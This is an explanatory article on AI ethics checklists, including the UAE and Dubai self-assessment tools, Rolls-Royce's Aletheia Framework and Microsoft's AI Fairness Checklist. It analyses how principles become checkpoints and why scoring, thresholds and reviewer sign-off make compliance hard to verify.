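# Ethics checklists for AI systems and the problem of measuring compliance

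## Ethical principles, checkpoints and compliance

An AI ethics checklist is a fixed set of questions or steps that an organisation works through for one AI system, such as a program that ranks job applicants. Each question or step is called a checkpoint and is based on a principle, which is a broad ethical aim, usually fairness, transparency, accountability or privacy. Governments, companies and research groups use these checklists to judge whether a system complies with the principles, which is harder than completing the checklist.

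Tools of this kind are common. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. It had 938 entries in July 2025, according to *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou et al., 2026). The entries include software libraries and training courses, so the number of checklists is smaller. More of the tools addressed transparency than any other aim.

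Several governments have written their own checklists. The UAE AI Office's *AI System Ethics Self-Assessment Tool* gives developers and users of a system a weighted score against the country's ethics guidelines. The Digital Cooperation Organization's *Responsible and Ethical AI* (2025) describes a questionnaire built on seven principles that the organisation's 16 member states adopted in February 2025. According to *U4SSC Case study Dubai, United Arab Emirates*, a report from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, Dubai's Roads and Transport Authority made a city version of the UAE tool compulsory for all its AI systems, ran it on 15 projects and found shortcomings it had overlooked.

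### How principles led to checklists

Ethical principles for AI came before the tools for applying them. In the second half of the 2010s, companies, ministries, universities and professional bodies published statements of how AI ought to behave. There were at least 84 by 2019, and they resembled one another. In *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) compared principles from 29 countries and found that transparency was cited most often. They also collected 121 attempts to put principles into effect, including 28 pieces of software, 26 guidelines, 16 algorithmic assessments and 6 checklists.

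Those attempts answered a complaint about the statements. A developer who reads that AI should be fair has learned nothing about which data to collect or which test to run. Researchers call this the principle–practice gap, and the best-known account of why it is hard to close comes from Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*. The lists of AI principles had converged on something close to the four classic principles of medical ethics (respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice), and the resemblance lent them credibility. Mittelstadt's argument is that medicine could make such principles work because of four things that AI development lacks:

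- Doctors and patients share an aim, the patient's health, and doctors have a fiduciary duty, an obligation to put the patient's interests first. A private AI company owes that duty to its shareholders.
- Medicine has a long professional history in which failures forced revisions. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, for instance, followed the Nazi experiments on prisoners. The ethics codes of the computing societies are short and theoretical by comparison.
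- Ethics committees, licensing boards and a stock of decided cases turn medical principles into everyday norms. AI development has no proven method for doing this.
- A negligent doctor can face a malpractice suit or lose the licence to practise. A software engineer whom a professional society expels can, in most countries, go on working.

The third point matters most for checklists. Mittelstadt argues that a detailed requirement cannot be deduced from a principle, because whoever writes it must also take account of the technology, the setting and local norms. Each step from principle to requirement therefore needs its own justification, which wide agreement on the principle does not provide. Concepts like fairness make this harder. Philosophers call them "essentially contested" because people can reasonably hold conflicting views of what they mean. The conflict stays hidden until somebody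 has to write a requirement.

Mittelstadt also doubted that people would use written ethical guidance in the intended spirit, because professionals often follow codes of conduct to the letter, or as a checklist, without much reflection. The paper cites a meta-analysis which found that a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless the organisation enforced it and made it part of its culture. That evidence concerns codes rather than checklists, and mostly codes outside computing, so it applies to AI checklists only by analogy, though the analogy seems fair.

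Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021) offered a partial reply in *Ethics as a service*. They argued that principles are like a constitution, which nobody faults for being useless for regulating medical appliances, and that detailed tools can do that work. But they found almost all existing tools either too flexible, so that a company could pick whichever reading of a principle suited it, or too strict to allow for context. Developers also tended to treat the tools as a one-off test to pass and then forget, and there was little evidence that using them changed anything. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (2025), a systematic review, repeated that empirically proven methods were lacking.

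The comparison with a constitution also leaves out the legislatures and courts that come between a constitution and a rule about medical appliances. They make the intermediate choices in public and can reverse them. For a checklist, the person who drafts the questions makes these choices, often without anyone remarking on it.

### Following transparency down to a question

The UAE tool is based on the government's national guidelines, *AI Ethics* (2022), which show how many such choices there are. The third of the eight principles reads "We will make AI systems transparent". People are unlikely to object to this principle, but there is no way to check whether a system complies with it.

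The next level down divides the sentence into four commitments. Developers should build systems whose failures they can trace and diagnose. Organisations should tell people when an AI system makes a significant decision about them. They should also be open about their data and algorithms, within the limits of privacy and intellectual property, and give reasonable justifications for outcomes. The choice among these commitments affects who gets what information. Tracing failures helps an engineer or an accident investigator but does little for a loan applicant, who would gain more from the notice or the justification.

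The first commitment leads to a guideline that developers should consider traceability for significant decisions, especially those that could cause loss, harm or damage. The guidelines define a significant decision as one with a potentially significant effect on at least one person, or on society when many small decisions add up. Developers still have to judge whether their system's decisions meet this definition, and the guideline does not apply to systems that fall outside it.

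The guideline then lists things to document: where the training data came from and how people collected and treated it, the design of the model, and changes to the code with the names of those who made them. The first item can be turned into a question that a developer could answer: does the team keep a written record of where its training data came from and how staff collected and treated it? But the drafters didn't specify how detailed the record should be, and they said only that it should be kept for a period "appropriate to the decision type or industry". They also wrote "should consider", which, read literally, means that a team that considered keeping a record and decided against it has complied.

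Other organisations started from much the same principles but grouped them differently. The UAE government treats explainability, the ability to give reasons for a particular decision, as a separate principle, while the Digital Cooperation Organization combines it with transparency. According to Morley and colleagues, the framework of Digital Catapult, a British innovation centre, places openness in communication under autonomy. Although none of these groupings is wrong, two organisations can both report that they checked for transparency when they checked different things.

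### The parts of a checkpoint

The question is only one part of a checkpoint. The table breaks down how the training-data question would work in a self-assessment under the rules Smart Dubai, the emirate's smart-city office, published for its version of the tool.

| Part | What it is | The training-data question |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | The aim for which the checkpoint stands | Transparency |
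| Question | What somebody must answer or do | Does the team keep a written record of where its training data came from and how staff collected and treated it? |
| Permitted answers | The replies that the form accepts | Full, Partial, None or Not applicable |
| Evidence | The document, test result or record behind the answer | The record itself, if anyone looks at it |
| Judge | The person who decides whether the answer is right | The team that gives the answer |
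| Consequence | What follows from a poor answer | A lower score and advice to do more before going ahead |

The last three rows largely determine how demanding a checkpoint is. If the team had to attach the record, an outside engineer read it, and a missing record stopped the launch, the checkpoint would be far harder to pass, even though the question's wording would be the same. The UAE AI Office says that it recommends the guidelines without making them compulsory, advises against going ahead below a certain level of performance, and does not audit or check its tool's results.

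The permitted answers also affect the score. Smart Dubai's tool gives 1 point for Full, 0.7 for Partial and 0 for both None and Not applicable. It leaves out guidelines that do not fit the type of decision, but if one of the remaining guidelines does not apply, a team that honestly says so scores the same as a team that ignored it, and would score higher by answering Partial.

### Who does the checking

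In a self-assessment, the organisation that builds or uses the system also assesses it. This is cheap and can start while the system is still an idea. The assessors know the system well, but they also have an interest in the result. Corrêa, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *Crossing the principle-practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving*, raised this objection to Google's guidebook for AI developers, which has worksheets but no standard of progress, so users have to evaluate themselves.

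An audit is an examination against stated criteria by someone independent of the team that built the system, though the auditor may work for the same company. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of them at Google, argued for such internal audits in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* because employees from a separate team can read the training data and inspect unfinished models before launch. Outsiders often see only the outputs of a finished product, sometimes after it has done harm, but they have less reason to worry about pleasing the company. The UAE government recommends an external audit for critical decisions, such as a verdict that could bring a life sentence.

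Certifying bodies award a public mark to systems or companies that meet their criteria. The OECD catalogue listed 24 schemes for trust or quality marks in July 2025. Their requirements mostly concern testing and operation, and less often design and data collection. Papademas and colleagues concluded that companies were using the schemes more to police themselves than as an independent check.

A conformity assessment is a legally required procedure in which a provider shows that a product meets the law's requirements before anyone sells or uses it. The product may not go on the market without one, so the assessment is binding in a way that voluntary tools are not. It does not always involve an outside examiner, because EU product law lets providers of many products carry out the assessment themselves.

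### Process and outcome

Some checkpoints assess what people did, while others assess the system itself. "Did the team test the hiring tool for bias?" is a check on process, and "Does the hiring tool treat men and women fairly?" is a check on outcome. The two are easy to confuse because lists tend to mix them. Under fairness, the UAE guidelines recommend that developers do reasonable data exploration or testing to find prejudicial tendencies. A team can meet this recommendation by running a test, regardless of the result. A few lines away, the guidelines also require that "significant decisions informed by the use of AI should be fair", which concerns outcome.

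In practice, most checks are on process. *Towards Trusted AI*, by Wirth, Maftei and colleagues at the German research centre DFKI, presents a scheme for ethics assessment that starts from about 160 questions published by UNESCO and adds performance indicators for each phase of a project. Most of the indicators describe activities, such as assembling an ethics board, choosing a fairness metric or defining a review procedure. A few describe results, such as energy consumption or the time needed to detect an incident.

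Their first trial, of an image generator that a school trains on its students' own artwork, shows how much a process check can leave undecided. Removing the weaker pictures from the training data improves the generator's output but makes the collection less representative of the students. The scheme requires a fairness objective and a way to measure it, but leaves the participants to agree on how much representativeness to give up for better pictures.

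There are still good reasons to check process. Many outcomes only become visible after launch, and an assessor can check in an afternoon whether a document exists. US law requires medical device makers to keep a file showing how they designed and tested each product. Raji and colleagues point out that aviation has used checklists for decades, with a proven benefit to safety. They advise against yes/no questions, preferring that engineers describe how they assessed a risk instead of ticking a box to say they did. They also say a checklist should relate to real failures and known hazards. Few AI ethics checklists can draw on a record of failures like aviation's.

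Still, as Mittelstadt objects, methods for building values into technology are largely "procedural, not functional". They bring ethical questions and affected people into the development process, but don't reliably show how far the finished product reflects the values. Outcome checks address that problem directly, but they require an agreed definition of the outcome first. Fairness has several definitions, some of which are incompatible with each other.

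### Reliability, validity, threshold and aggregation

An assessment that produces a grade or score is a measurement, and four ideas from measurement theory help in judging it.

Reliability is the degree to which different assessors, or repeated assessments, give the same result. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilograms and then 74 a minute later is unreliable. A checkpoint is also unreliable if one assessor marks a half-finished data record as Partial and another marks the same record as None.

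Validity is the degree to which a measure captures the quality it is named after. A spelling test can give a child the same mark every time and still be a poor measure of how well the child writes. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of AI ethics principles from 257 research papers and found no case of anyone tracing a measurement of one component, such as the model, to a harm users later experienced. The measures may still be useful as warnings, but none of those papers showed whether a good score means less harm.

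Only 213 of the 791 measures (26.9%) had an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of the papers that gave one discussed where to set the threshold that separates passing from failing. Some of the transparency criteria specified only that a good explanation should be "sparse" or "stable", which leaves each practitioner to decide how sparse or stable is enough.

Smart Dubai's aggregation rule combines a team's answers into one score, so good answers on some guidelines can make up for failures on others. The rule multiplies the points for each guideline by a weight, adds up the results and divides by the highest possible total. A score above 70% is rated "decent", and one from 50% to 70% is rated moderate. Whatever the weights are, a team that answers Partial to everything scores exactly 70%, so changing one answer to Full lifts it into the top band. The tool does show an alert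 for each highly recommended guideline on which a team took no measures, and Smart Dubai warns that 100% does not mean that a system is fully ethical.

The Digital Cooperation Organization rejects this kind of trade between principles and rates six categories of risk separately. Users rate severity and likelihood from 1 to 5. For each category, the tool averages the severity ratings and the likelihood ratings, then multiplies the two averages. A result of up to 2 is low risk, above 2 and up to 9 is medium, and above 9 is high. Averaging can also hide a serious risk here. Suppose a category covers two risks, one rated 5 for both severity and likelihood and the other rated 1 for both. The first alone would score 25, the worst possible result, but both averages are 3, so the category scores 9 and is rated medium.

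## The Aletheia Framework of Rolls-Royce: 32 steps with evidence

Rolls-Royce, the British maker of jet engines, has an AI ethics checklist called the Aletheia Framework. A team using it writes down its evidence for each of 32 steps, and a reviewer decides whether the evidence is good enough, without producing a score. The company published the checklist in December 2020 for anyone to use free. A year later it reworded many of the steps in *The Aletheia Framework 2.0* and added a spreadsheet for finding bias.

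The steps cover three areas. Steps 1 to 9, on social impact, deal mostly with suppliers and with employees and their skills. Steps 10 to 21, on accuracy and trust, cover safety, training data and monitoring. Steps 22 to 32, on governance, cover personal data, security and accountability.

The emphasis on employees comes from the framework's history. Rolls-Royce wanted AI to take over inspections that people did by eye in dark rooms. Lee Glazier, the company's head of digital integrity, led the team that designed the framework. The work began with worries about job losses from automation, according to UNSW BusinessThink in *Rolls-Royce's Aletheia Framework*, and the team consulted unions and works councils. The company also had to show that robot inspections worked, as Bhangu, one of its regional presidents, wrote in *Strengthening Our Future With Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. *The Aletheia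 Framework 2.0 FAQ* explains that the company's assurance experts took their aims from documents such as the EU's ethics guidelines and the Asilomar AI Principles, which AI researchers drew up in 2017. The experts turned those aims into a procedure using the company's safety principles for jet engines.

### What the 32 steps demand

The steps require a team to do quite different kinds of work. The table groups them by the main kind, though several combine two.

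| Main demand | Steps | Example | What an outsider could verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement | 3, 13–15, 21–23, 30, 31 | Say whether the system uses personal data (22) | That the statement exists, and sometimes that it is true |
| An analysis | 2, 4, 6, 9–11, 32 | Study which job roles may change (4) | That the document exists; judging its quality takes expertise |
| A consultation | 5, 7, 8 | Talk frequently with employees and others affected (8) | Minutes and dates, and the memories of those who took part |
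| A specialist's approval | 27–29 | Get an export control manager to approve the data flows (27) | The signature, and whether the signer is a specialist |
| A technical control | 16–20, 24–26 | Run an automated monitor (17) | Whether the control works, by testing it |
| An outcome | 1, 12 | Show that the system improves well-being (1) | Little, without an agreed measure and a comparison |

Technical controls are the easiest to verify. An outsider with access to the system can feed it a corrupted file or an absurd result and see whether an alarm goes off. Some statements are also easy to verify. Step 30, for example, requires a named business owner, whom an outsider can call. Consultations leave evidence, but step 8 sets no frequency, so it is unclear whether one meeting a year counts as frequent.

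Step 1 is the hardest to verify. It requires a team to show that the system improves the well-being of employees or the public, for instance through safer work or higher job satisfaction. To test this, an outsider would need figures from before and after the launch and a way to rule out other causes. Step 1 is also optional, even though it names the clearest outcome on the list, because step 2 allows a business case "instead of" it.

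In the 2021 booklet, approval steps 28 and 29 have identical text under the headings "Confidential information" and "Cyber security". Both require the team to declare all confidential information to an IT security expert, discuss it and get the expert's approval for the protections. The duplicate is probably a copying error. In the first version, Rolls-Royce's *The Aletheia Framework*, step 29 required a certified IT security expert to assess and approve all systems, and the version for cancer medicine still has a separate step 29. Rolls-Royce also answered the original step 29 in its own worksheet, writing that all systems go through its information assurance process.

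If a team follows the booklet literally, the error allows a system that handles no confidential information to pass both steps without a security expert looking at it. The revision also dropped the word "certified", so the expert no longer needs a formal qualification.

### The five continuing checks

Steps 16 to 20 set up checks that continue after a system goes into use. Rolls-Royce says these checks identify drift, which happens when a system's outputs gradually stop meeting expectations, often because conditions have changed.

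Suppose a factory uses a camera and an AI model to look for cracks in 1,000 metal parts a day. About 30 parts have cracks, and at first the model flags all of them. Then the lamp above the conveyor belt slowly dims, the photographs get darker, and the model starts to miss 10 of the 30. The five checks would work like this:

- **Step 16** is a sense check, which compares the outputs with their likely range. If the factory expects between 15 and 45 flagged parts a day, 20 raises no alarm. A range of 25 to 35 would catch the problem but would also raise false alarms on many ordinary days.
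- **Step 17** is an automated test on stored data with known answers. The factory might run the model on the same 200 photographs every hour, which would reveal a faulty software update. But staff took those photographs under the bright lamp, so the model still gets them right.
- **Step 18** is an independent check, in which a person or another approved method reassesses some of the same cases. If an inspector examines 50 parts a day by hand, the chance of finding at least one missed crack is about 40% on any one day and 92% over five days. It would be lower if the inspector looked only at the dark photographs.
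- **Step 19** checks that the right number of assessments took place. The camera saw 1,000 parts and the model gave 1,000 results, so the check passes. It would catch a camera that skipped parts.
- **Step 20** checks that data arrives undamaged. A common method is a checksum, a short number that a computer calculates from a file before sending it and again on arrival. The dark photographs arrive intact, so the numbers match.

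Only step 18 detects this drift, and how soon it does so depends on the sample size. The 2020 version required an independent assessment of "the same data". The 2021 version requires only "a proportion" of it and sets no minimum. Rolls-Royce also doesn't say how wide the range in step 16 may be, so a team could install all five checks and still miss a serious problem for months.

The company's own use of the checks is more demanding than the booklet. About 3,000 of its engines are in the air at any time, and it analyses their data on the ground to find faults early. TechInformed reported that every 12 minutes the system processes data from half a million flights and compares the result with a known answer to 10 decimal places. It also runs the same data through different algorithms. Glazier argued that a malfunctioning system would almost never match the answer that precisely. That seems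 right for a malfunction, but the test is weaker evidence of how the system handles new flights that differ from the stored ones.

Rolls-Royce claimed at the launch, in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2020), that the five checks also detect bias if comprehensively applied. They may, but none of them requires separate results for different groups. A hiring tool could reject more women than equally qualified men while its total number of rejections stayed within the expected range. If the approved answers in step 17 came from past decisions with the same bias, the tool would pass that test too.

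### Step 15: bias in training data

Step 15 deals with bias before launch. The aim printed beside it is an outcome, that AI systems must be free from bias or prejudice, but the step requires only a clear statement of how the team made sure that its training data has "no unintentional or unethical biases".

Rolls-Royce allows for deliberate bias, and gives the example of a system that looks for anomalies. Cracks are rare, so a model trained on an ordinary mix of parts may see too few of them to learn what they look like. The team may need to add pictures of cracked parts. A reviewer therefore has to know why a data set differs from the real world before rejecting it for that difference.

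Rolls-Royce's worksheet for its Intelligent Borescope is an example of what a team might file. Inspectors push a borescope, a small camera, inside an engine to look at parts such as turbine blades, and the AI helps them find and measure features in the pictures. As evidence for step 15, the company wrote that it had collected data from a diverse set of engines, with different life cycles, operations, airlines, kits and inspectors.

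These are sensible things to vary, but the answer has no numbers and would still be true if 95% of the pictures came from two airlines. To reject it, a reviewer would need to know how many pictures came from each kind of engine, what share of the fleet each kind makes up, and how often the model misses damage in each.

The second completed worksheet comes from Musiio, a start-up whose AI labels songs so that music companies can search their catalogues. In the worksheet, which Rolls-Royce published as an example, Musiio answered step 15 by pointing out that its AI never sees the artists and so can't judge them by their looks. Most of its labels concern features such as key and tempo, and it said it put a lot of effort into designing its data sets. The point about looks is a good one, but it concerns the AI's input, and the answer doesn't describe which music is in the training data.

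At step 14, Musiio reported that the AI was consistently around 90% accurate, compared with 50% to 75% for people who label thousands of songs. The worksheet doesn't break this down by genre, so accuracy could be much lower in some genres than in others. For example, if familiar genres made up 85% of the catalogue and the AI were right on 95% of those songs, it could be right on only 62% of the rest and still average 90%.

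Better evidence would help, but a reviewer still couldn't tell from the framework whether a system passes, because it doesn't set the largest acceptable difference between groups. Suppose the borescope team reported that its model misses 2% of damaged blades in engines from mild climates and 6% in engines from deserts. Rolls-Royce leaves the reviewer to decide whether that difference is acceptable. The reviewer could reasonably pass the model because people miss more damaged blades, or fail it because missed damage is dangerous.

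### Sign-off by a reviewer

Rolls-Royce accepts as evidence anything from a prose explanation to existing documents, code libraries and links to data stores. The evidence must be robust enough for the person who signs off the product to judge that the ethical aim will be met in use, so in practice that person decides whether a step is complete.

The 2021 booklet describes the 32 steps as challenges that an organisation must satisfy before it deems a project trustworthy. In the FAQ, however, the company says that some steps won't be relevant to every project and that a team should give a clear rationale for leaving one out. It also says that the framework assumes positive intent and some awareness of safety, and that a superficial assessment will have little value. The framework therefore offers little protection against a team that wants to get a weak product approved.

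Musiio's worksheet shows how the rule on skipping works. At step 28, the founders wrote that they couldn't afford an outside security expert and worried about exposing their intellectual property. They would manage security themselves while the company was under five years old and until a later round of funding. At step 29 they wrote "As above, 28." No independent expert had approved anything, so the step's requirement wasn't met, yet Rolls-Royce recommends the worksheet as a model for firms without IT experts. This approach has some merit, because Musiio lost nothing by telling the truth and readers can learn about a real weakness. Smart Dubai's tool, by contrast, gives no points for an honest "Not applicable". But a worksheet with an entry beside every step may include several steps that the team didn't carry out.

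Rolls-Royce doesn't specify who the reviewer should be. Glazier told UNSW BusinessThink that people inside the company know he will check that their projects follow the guidelines. He is a senior specialist from outside the project teams, which makes his role close to that of an internal auditor. There may be no comparable reviewer at a start-up like Musiio, where the two founders hold ultimate responsibility for the AI and are the only people who can see its source code. Neither completed worksheet shows who reviewed it or includes a verdict on any step.

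Several of the borescope answers would give a strict reviewer reason to object:

- Step 30 requires a clearly identified business owner who is accountable for the system's outcomes. The answer names nobody and explains that the inspector makes the final decision on each engine.
- Step 14 requires a comparison with human performance. The answer reports that the tool cuts processing time by more than 75%, and gives no figure for how much damage it finds or misses.
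- Step 18 requires an independent check in the running system. The answer lists four validation tests, including one on unseen data, without saying whether anyone repeats them once the tool is in service.
- Step 20 requires faultless transmission of data. The answer describes how the tool stores its data and what the log file contains.

Step 8, on communication with employees, is missing from the published sheet. Other answers are better. At step 10, for instance, the team refers to a risk review with scores and actions, which a colleague could look up. The project may well have met every step and kept the proof in internal files. But the company chose this worksheet as a public example, so it presumably considers such answers acceptable, though another reviewer might not.

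Sign-off works better for engine parts because the inspector has a drawing with tolerances. If the drawing allows a blade to be 0.1 millimetres too thick and it is 0.3 millimetres too thick, two inspectors will reject it. The framework takes written evidence, named responsibility and continuous monitoring from Rolls-Royce's safety work, but it has no equivalent of the tolerances. A signature on a completed worksheet shows that one person was satisfied, and the reliability of that judgement depends on who the person was and what they looked at.

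### One page and a closed algorithm

Rolls-Royce defends the framework's brevity by saying that a single page is easier to read and update. Glazier said that most of the guidance his team drew on ran to about 100 pages and that no data scientist would read it all. The company also saves time by screening projects first. Glazier estimates that only about 0.1% of them then have to complete the framework, and most of the others don't involve AI. That figure may be reasonable, but the screening questions are as important as the 32 steps, because a project they wrongly exclude gets no ethics review under the framework.

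The argument about length is plausible, because a long document is useless if nobody reads it. But the single page works at Rolls-Royce partly because many other documents support it. The framework belongs to a larger set of assurance checks called the Digital Product Integrity Passport, and the borescope answers refer repeatedly to company software standards, export control procedures and security processes. A firm that downloads the page gets none of these. Musiio had to answer the same questions largely from its founders' own knowledge.

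The company also presents it as an advantage that the framework does not examine the algorithm itself. When it announced the second version, Rolls-Royce (2021) argued that algorithms are highly complex, often commercially sensitive and always evolving, and that checking inputs and outputs is faster and works for any kind of AI.

Much of this is right. A modern model consists largely of numbers learned from data, and reading them rarely shows whether it treats people fairly. The model affects people through its outputs, which an assessor can test without seeing any trade secrets. The point about constant change is weaker, because it is a reason to repeat an examination after each update, and many models don't change between updates.

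Output checks can also miss a model that relies on the wrong feature. Suppose most pictures of damaged blades in the training data came from one type of camera, which gives images a slight blue tint. The model might learn to detect the tint instead of the damage. If the stored test pictures came from the same cameras, it would do well on them and fail when an airline bought new cameras. An engineer who examined which parts of a picture influenced the model might notice this before launch. Rolls-Royce acknowledges part of the problem in the FAQ, where it says the checks can show that something has gone wrong but not what.

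The 2021 version of step 11 requires teams to assess their algorithms for bias or discrimination, and the new spreadsheet is meant to help them do so, but neither the borescope team's worksheet nor Musiio's reports the result of such an assessment. The borescope team wrote that development follows company software standards, and Musiio wrote that its classifiers are documented and well understood but that the models are confidential.

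### Case studies and later use

Apart from the borescope and Musiio, the best-known case is in cancer treatment. Matthew Katz, an American radiation oncologist, became interested in the framework soon after its launch and worked with British and American colleagues on an oncology version, which Rolls-Royce published. They rewrote step 15 to cover nomograms, charts that doctors use to predict how a patient will fare, and asked for openness about how well these apply to other groups of patients. The evidence column is blank, and so is step 21, on sparse training data. The sheet is a template and doesn't show that any hospital has assessed a system with it. *Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence in Radiotherapy*, a short article by Hallows, Glazier and colleagues (2022), recommended frameworks of this kind to oncologists. Two of the five authors worked for Rolls-Royce.

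Marianne Aznar, a radiotherapy physicist in the oncology group, warned in Manchester Cancer Research Centre's *The ALETHEIA framework in radiation oncology* that people come to rely too much on an automated system once it seems to perform well. She added that reviewing the AI's work properly still took almost as long as doing it from scratch. Over-reliance is also a concern for the borescope, because the team relied on the inspector's judgement in its answers to steps 3, 13 and 30. The team's case therefore depends on inspectors staying alert while working much faster than before.

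The Institute for Ethical AI in Education drew on the framework's structure for its own guidelines. There is little evidence of wider use. Gorski (2021), in *Updated AI ethics toolkit publishing in December*, reported nearly 2,000 downloads in less than a year, which shows interest but not how many people completed a worksheet. The entry for the *Aletheia Framework* in the OECD's catalogue mentions developers who found that it "aided their innovation", but it lists no use cases, and the OECD doesn't vet the tools.

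Rolls-Royce says on its web page for *The Aletheia Framework* that it uses the framework in its own business, and it still offers the 2021 booklet. In the booklet's foreword, the company's chief executive at the time promised that organisations following the framework "can be sure that their AI project is fair, trustworthy and ethical". On the web page, the company disclaims any guarantee of the guide's accuracy, completeness or fitness for purpose. Glazier has since worked on five further frameworks as a route to certifying AI that could endanger lives. He has also developed a separate governance system, QA4AI, which, according to MIT Technology Review, Rolls-Royce proposes to use for fully automated applications.

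## Microsoft's fairness checklist and the work of developers

Microsoft's fairness checklist was developed with the kind of people who would have to use it, whereas the Rolls-Royce framework was written by assurance experts. For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) interviewed practitioners, mostly product managers, data scientists and engineers, and revised a draft checklist with them. Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft Research, and the fourth, Michael Madaio, then at Carnegie Mellon University, was a summer intern there.

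They chose this method because few AI ethics checklists had involved their users in the design, and checklists had sometimes failed in other fields. After several airline crashes in the 1980s that involved misused checklists, researchers found that pilots missed critical actions because they skipped items that seemed redundant or ran several together. Aircraft manufacturers had often written the lists, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures.

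The 48 participants came from 12 technology companies and worked on 37 products, services or consulting projects. The study began with 14 interviews of 60 to 90 minutes about how teams dealt with fairness. Meanwhile, two of the researchers and some colleagues drafted a checklist based on earlier ones. In a first round of workshops, 19 participants stuck notes beside items they would change and coloured dots on those that would be easy or hard for their teams. The researchers then revised the draft and drew storyboards of teams using it well and badly. In a second round, 21 participants discussed the revised checklist and the storyboards.

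The researchers recruited participants through mailing lists, social media and their own contacts. People who already cared about fairness were probably more likely to reply, so the study describes the problems such people run into but does not show how common those problems are.

### Incentives, time and authority

Most of the fairness work participants described was informal. One participant's team had no process or tools for it. An engineer occasionally spotted something that looked unfair, and the team discussed it and found a fix.

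The developers' incentives favoured speed. "I get paid to go fast," said a software engineer whose competitors worked to a weekly schedule. A product manager said that when time runs short, teams first drop tasks that aren't part of an official process, even when everyone cares. Another manager found it hard to justify spending resources on fairness because the work wouldn't improve any of the metrics the team had focused on for years.

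Participants also lacked authority. One complained that there was no point at which anybody was supposed to speak up, so anyone who raised a concern was the "annoying squeaky wheel". The same participant called it "magic" when a chief technology officer told staff to think about ethics, but still couldn't enforce anything in an organisation of a thousand people, and could only write a list of questions and hope that managers would back it. A designer recalled senior employees, whose own positions made this easier to say, telling a room of junior designers to do the ethical thing and not worry about their careers.

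Many participants liked the idea of a checklist because an employee can raise a problem without looking like a troublemaker if a fairness review is an official step. One product manager had seen a checklist help with accessibility for disabled users by making it clear what teams had to fix. Even then, teams kept releasing products with known problems for a while before they began to hold them back. This suggests that the checklist needed time and support from managers to work.

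### The six stages

The final version of Madaio and colleagues' *AI Fairness Checklist* follows the stages of product development, whereas many earlier checklists group their questions by principle. It was organized this way because the participants felt strongly that a checklist should fit the way they already worked. For each stage, it suggests meetings at which a team might go through the items. The researchers borrowed this idea from medicine, where such moments are called pause points.

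| Stage | Sample item | Decision to which it attaches |
|---|---|---|
| Envision | Consider whether the system should exist and, if so, whether it should use AI (1.1) | Whether to approve the project, at a greenlighting meeting |
| Define | Define fairness criteria and the acceptable deviation from them (2.3) | What to build, at a specification or design review |
| Prototype | Test with diverse users and break down the results by group (3.4) | Whether to continue, at a go/no-go discussion |
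| Build | Assess the production system against the fairness criteria (4.3) | Whether the product is ready, at a ship review |
| Launch | Set up a process for deciding when to roll back or shut down the system (5.3) | Whether to release it, at the last review before launch |
| Evolve | Monitor the fairness criteria (6.2) | Whether to keep, change or withdraw the system, at a regular product review |

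If someone questions the purpose of a hiring tool at the greenlighting meeting, the team can still change its plans. At the ship review, the same question would delay a finished product, and people paid to work quickly would have more reason to dismiss it.

For most items in the first four stages, the team does a piece of work, scrutinises it for harm to different groups and revises it. If the team can't remove the harm, it should document why and "consider aborting development". A team that considers stopping and then carries on has followed the item, as with "should consider" in the UAE guidelines, but it has at least left a written reason that others can question.

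Participants expected two kinds of item to be especially difficult. The first is getting the views of people the system will affect, which the checklist includes in each of the first four stages. Most participants thought they lacked the resources or methods to do this. The second is monitoring after launch. Product teams typically tracked speed, revenue and the number of users, but not fairness, even if they had tested for it before launch. The researchers kept both kinds of item, partly to push companies to change.

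The method also depends on teams already holding these meetings. Participants from start-ups said they had no formal process for any part of software development, so they could use the questions but had no official review to add them to. Consultants had a different problem, because they hand a system over to a customer and may never see how it performs.

### Criteria without thresholds

Under item 2.3, each team defines its own fairness criteria and decides how to assess them, who will do it, what data the assessment needs and how much deviation is acceptable. The checklist doesn't set a number that a system must reach.

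Part of the reason, according to the preamble, is that no single definition of fairness suits every use of AI, some definitions are incompatible, and the groups most at risk differ from product to product. A speech recogniser might fail people with certain accents, while a hiring tool might fail people with gaps in their employment, so a threshold that made sense for one could be useless for the other.

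Practitioners also raised the usual objection to ethics checklists, that people will tick the boxes and think they are done. One participant recalled that developers had worked through software security checklists and assumed they were safe, but "they were not good." Another feared that an item counting a team's achievements would become "easy to game, without making things more fair." A third said that the way companies reward product managers encourages them to look as if they have done the right thing.

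Madaio and colleagues responded by designing the items to start discussions, using verbs such as "scrutinize" and "define" instead of yes/no questions. They modeled the checklist on those used in structural engineering, which ensure that the right people have met and discussed the risks, many of which nobody can list in advance. The comparison is a good one, but the researchers acknowledge that little research has examined whether the engineering checklists work.

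Leaving out thresholds makes compliance much harder to verify. Suppose two companies build speech recognisers that both mishear 8% of words on average and 18% for speakers with one regional accent. The first company allows an accent group's error rate to exceed the average by at most 5 percentage points, and the second allows 12. The gap is 10 points, so the first product fails and the second passes, although they perform identically and both companies have completed item 2.3. A third company that tests only by age and gender might never notice the gap. An auditor could confirm that each company applied its own criteria, but couldn't tell from the completed checklists which product was fairer, or whether any was fair enough.

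A team that follows item 2.3 sets a tolerance before it builds the prototype, so an auditor can compare the later test results with that tolerance. Rolls-Royce's step on biased data doesn't provide this. However, the items for assessing the prototype and the finished system again list acceptable deviation among the things to consider, so a team could loosen its tolerance after seeing the results. A dated copy of the original criteria would show the change. The preamble advises teams to document their considerations, but no item specifically requires such a copy.

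The checklist is also only a starting point, and teams may add, revise or remove items. Two completed copies may therefore contain different questions.

### The work of adapting the checklist

Adapting the checklist takes more effort than the instruction to customise it implies. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations to adapt the checklist to their own projects while thinking aloud. Only three had used it before, so much of the evidence is about how people expected to use it.

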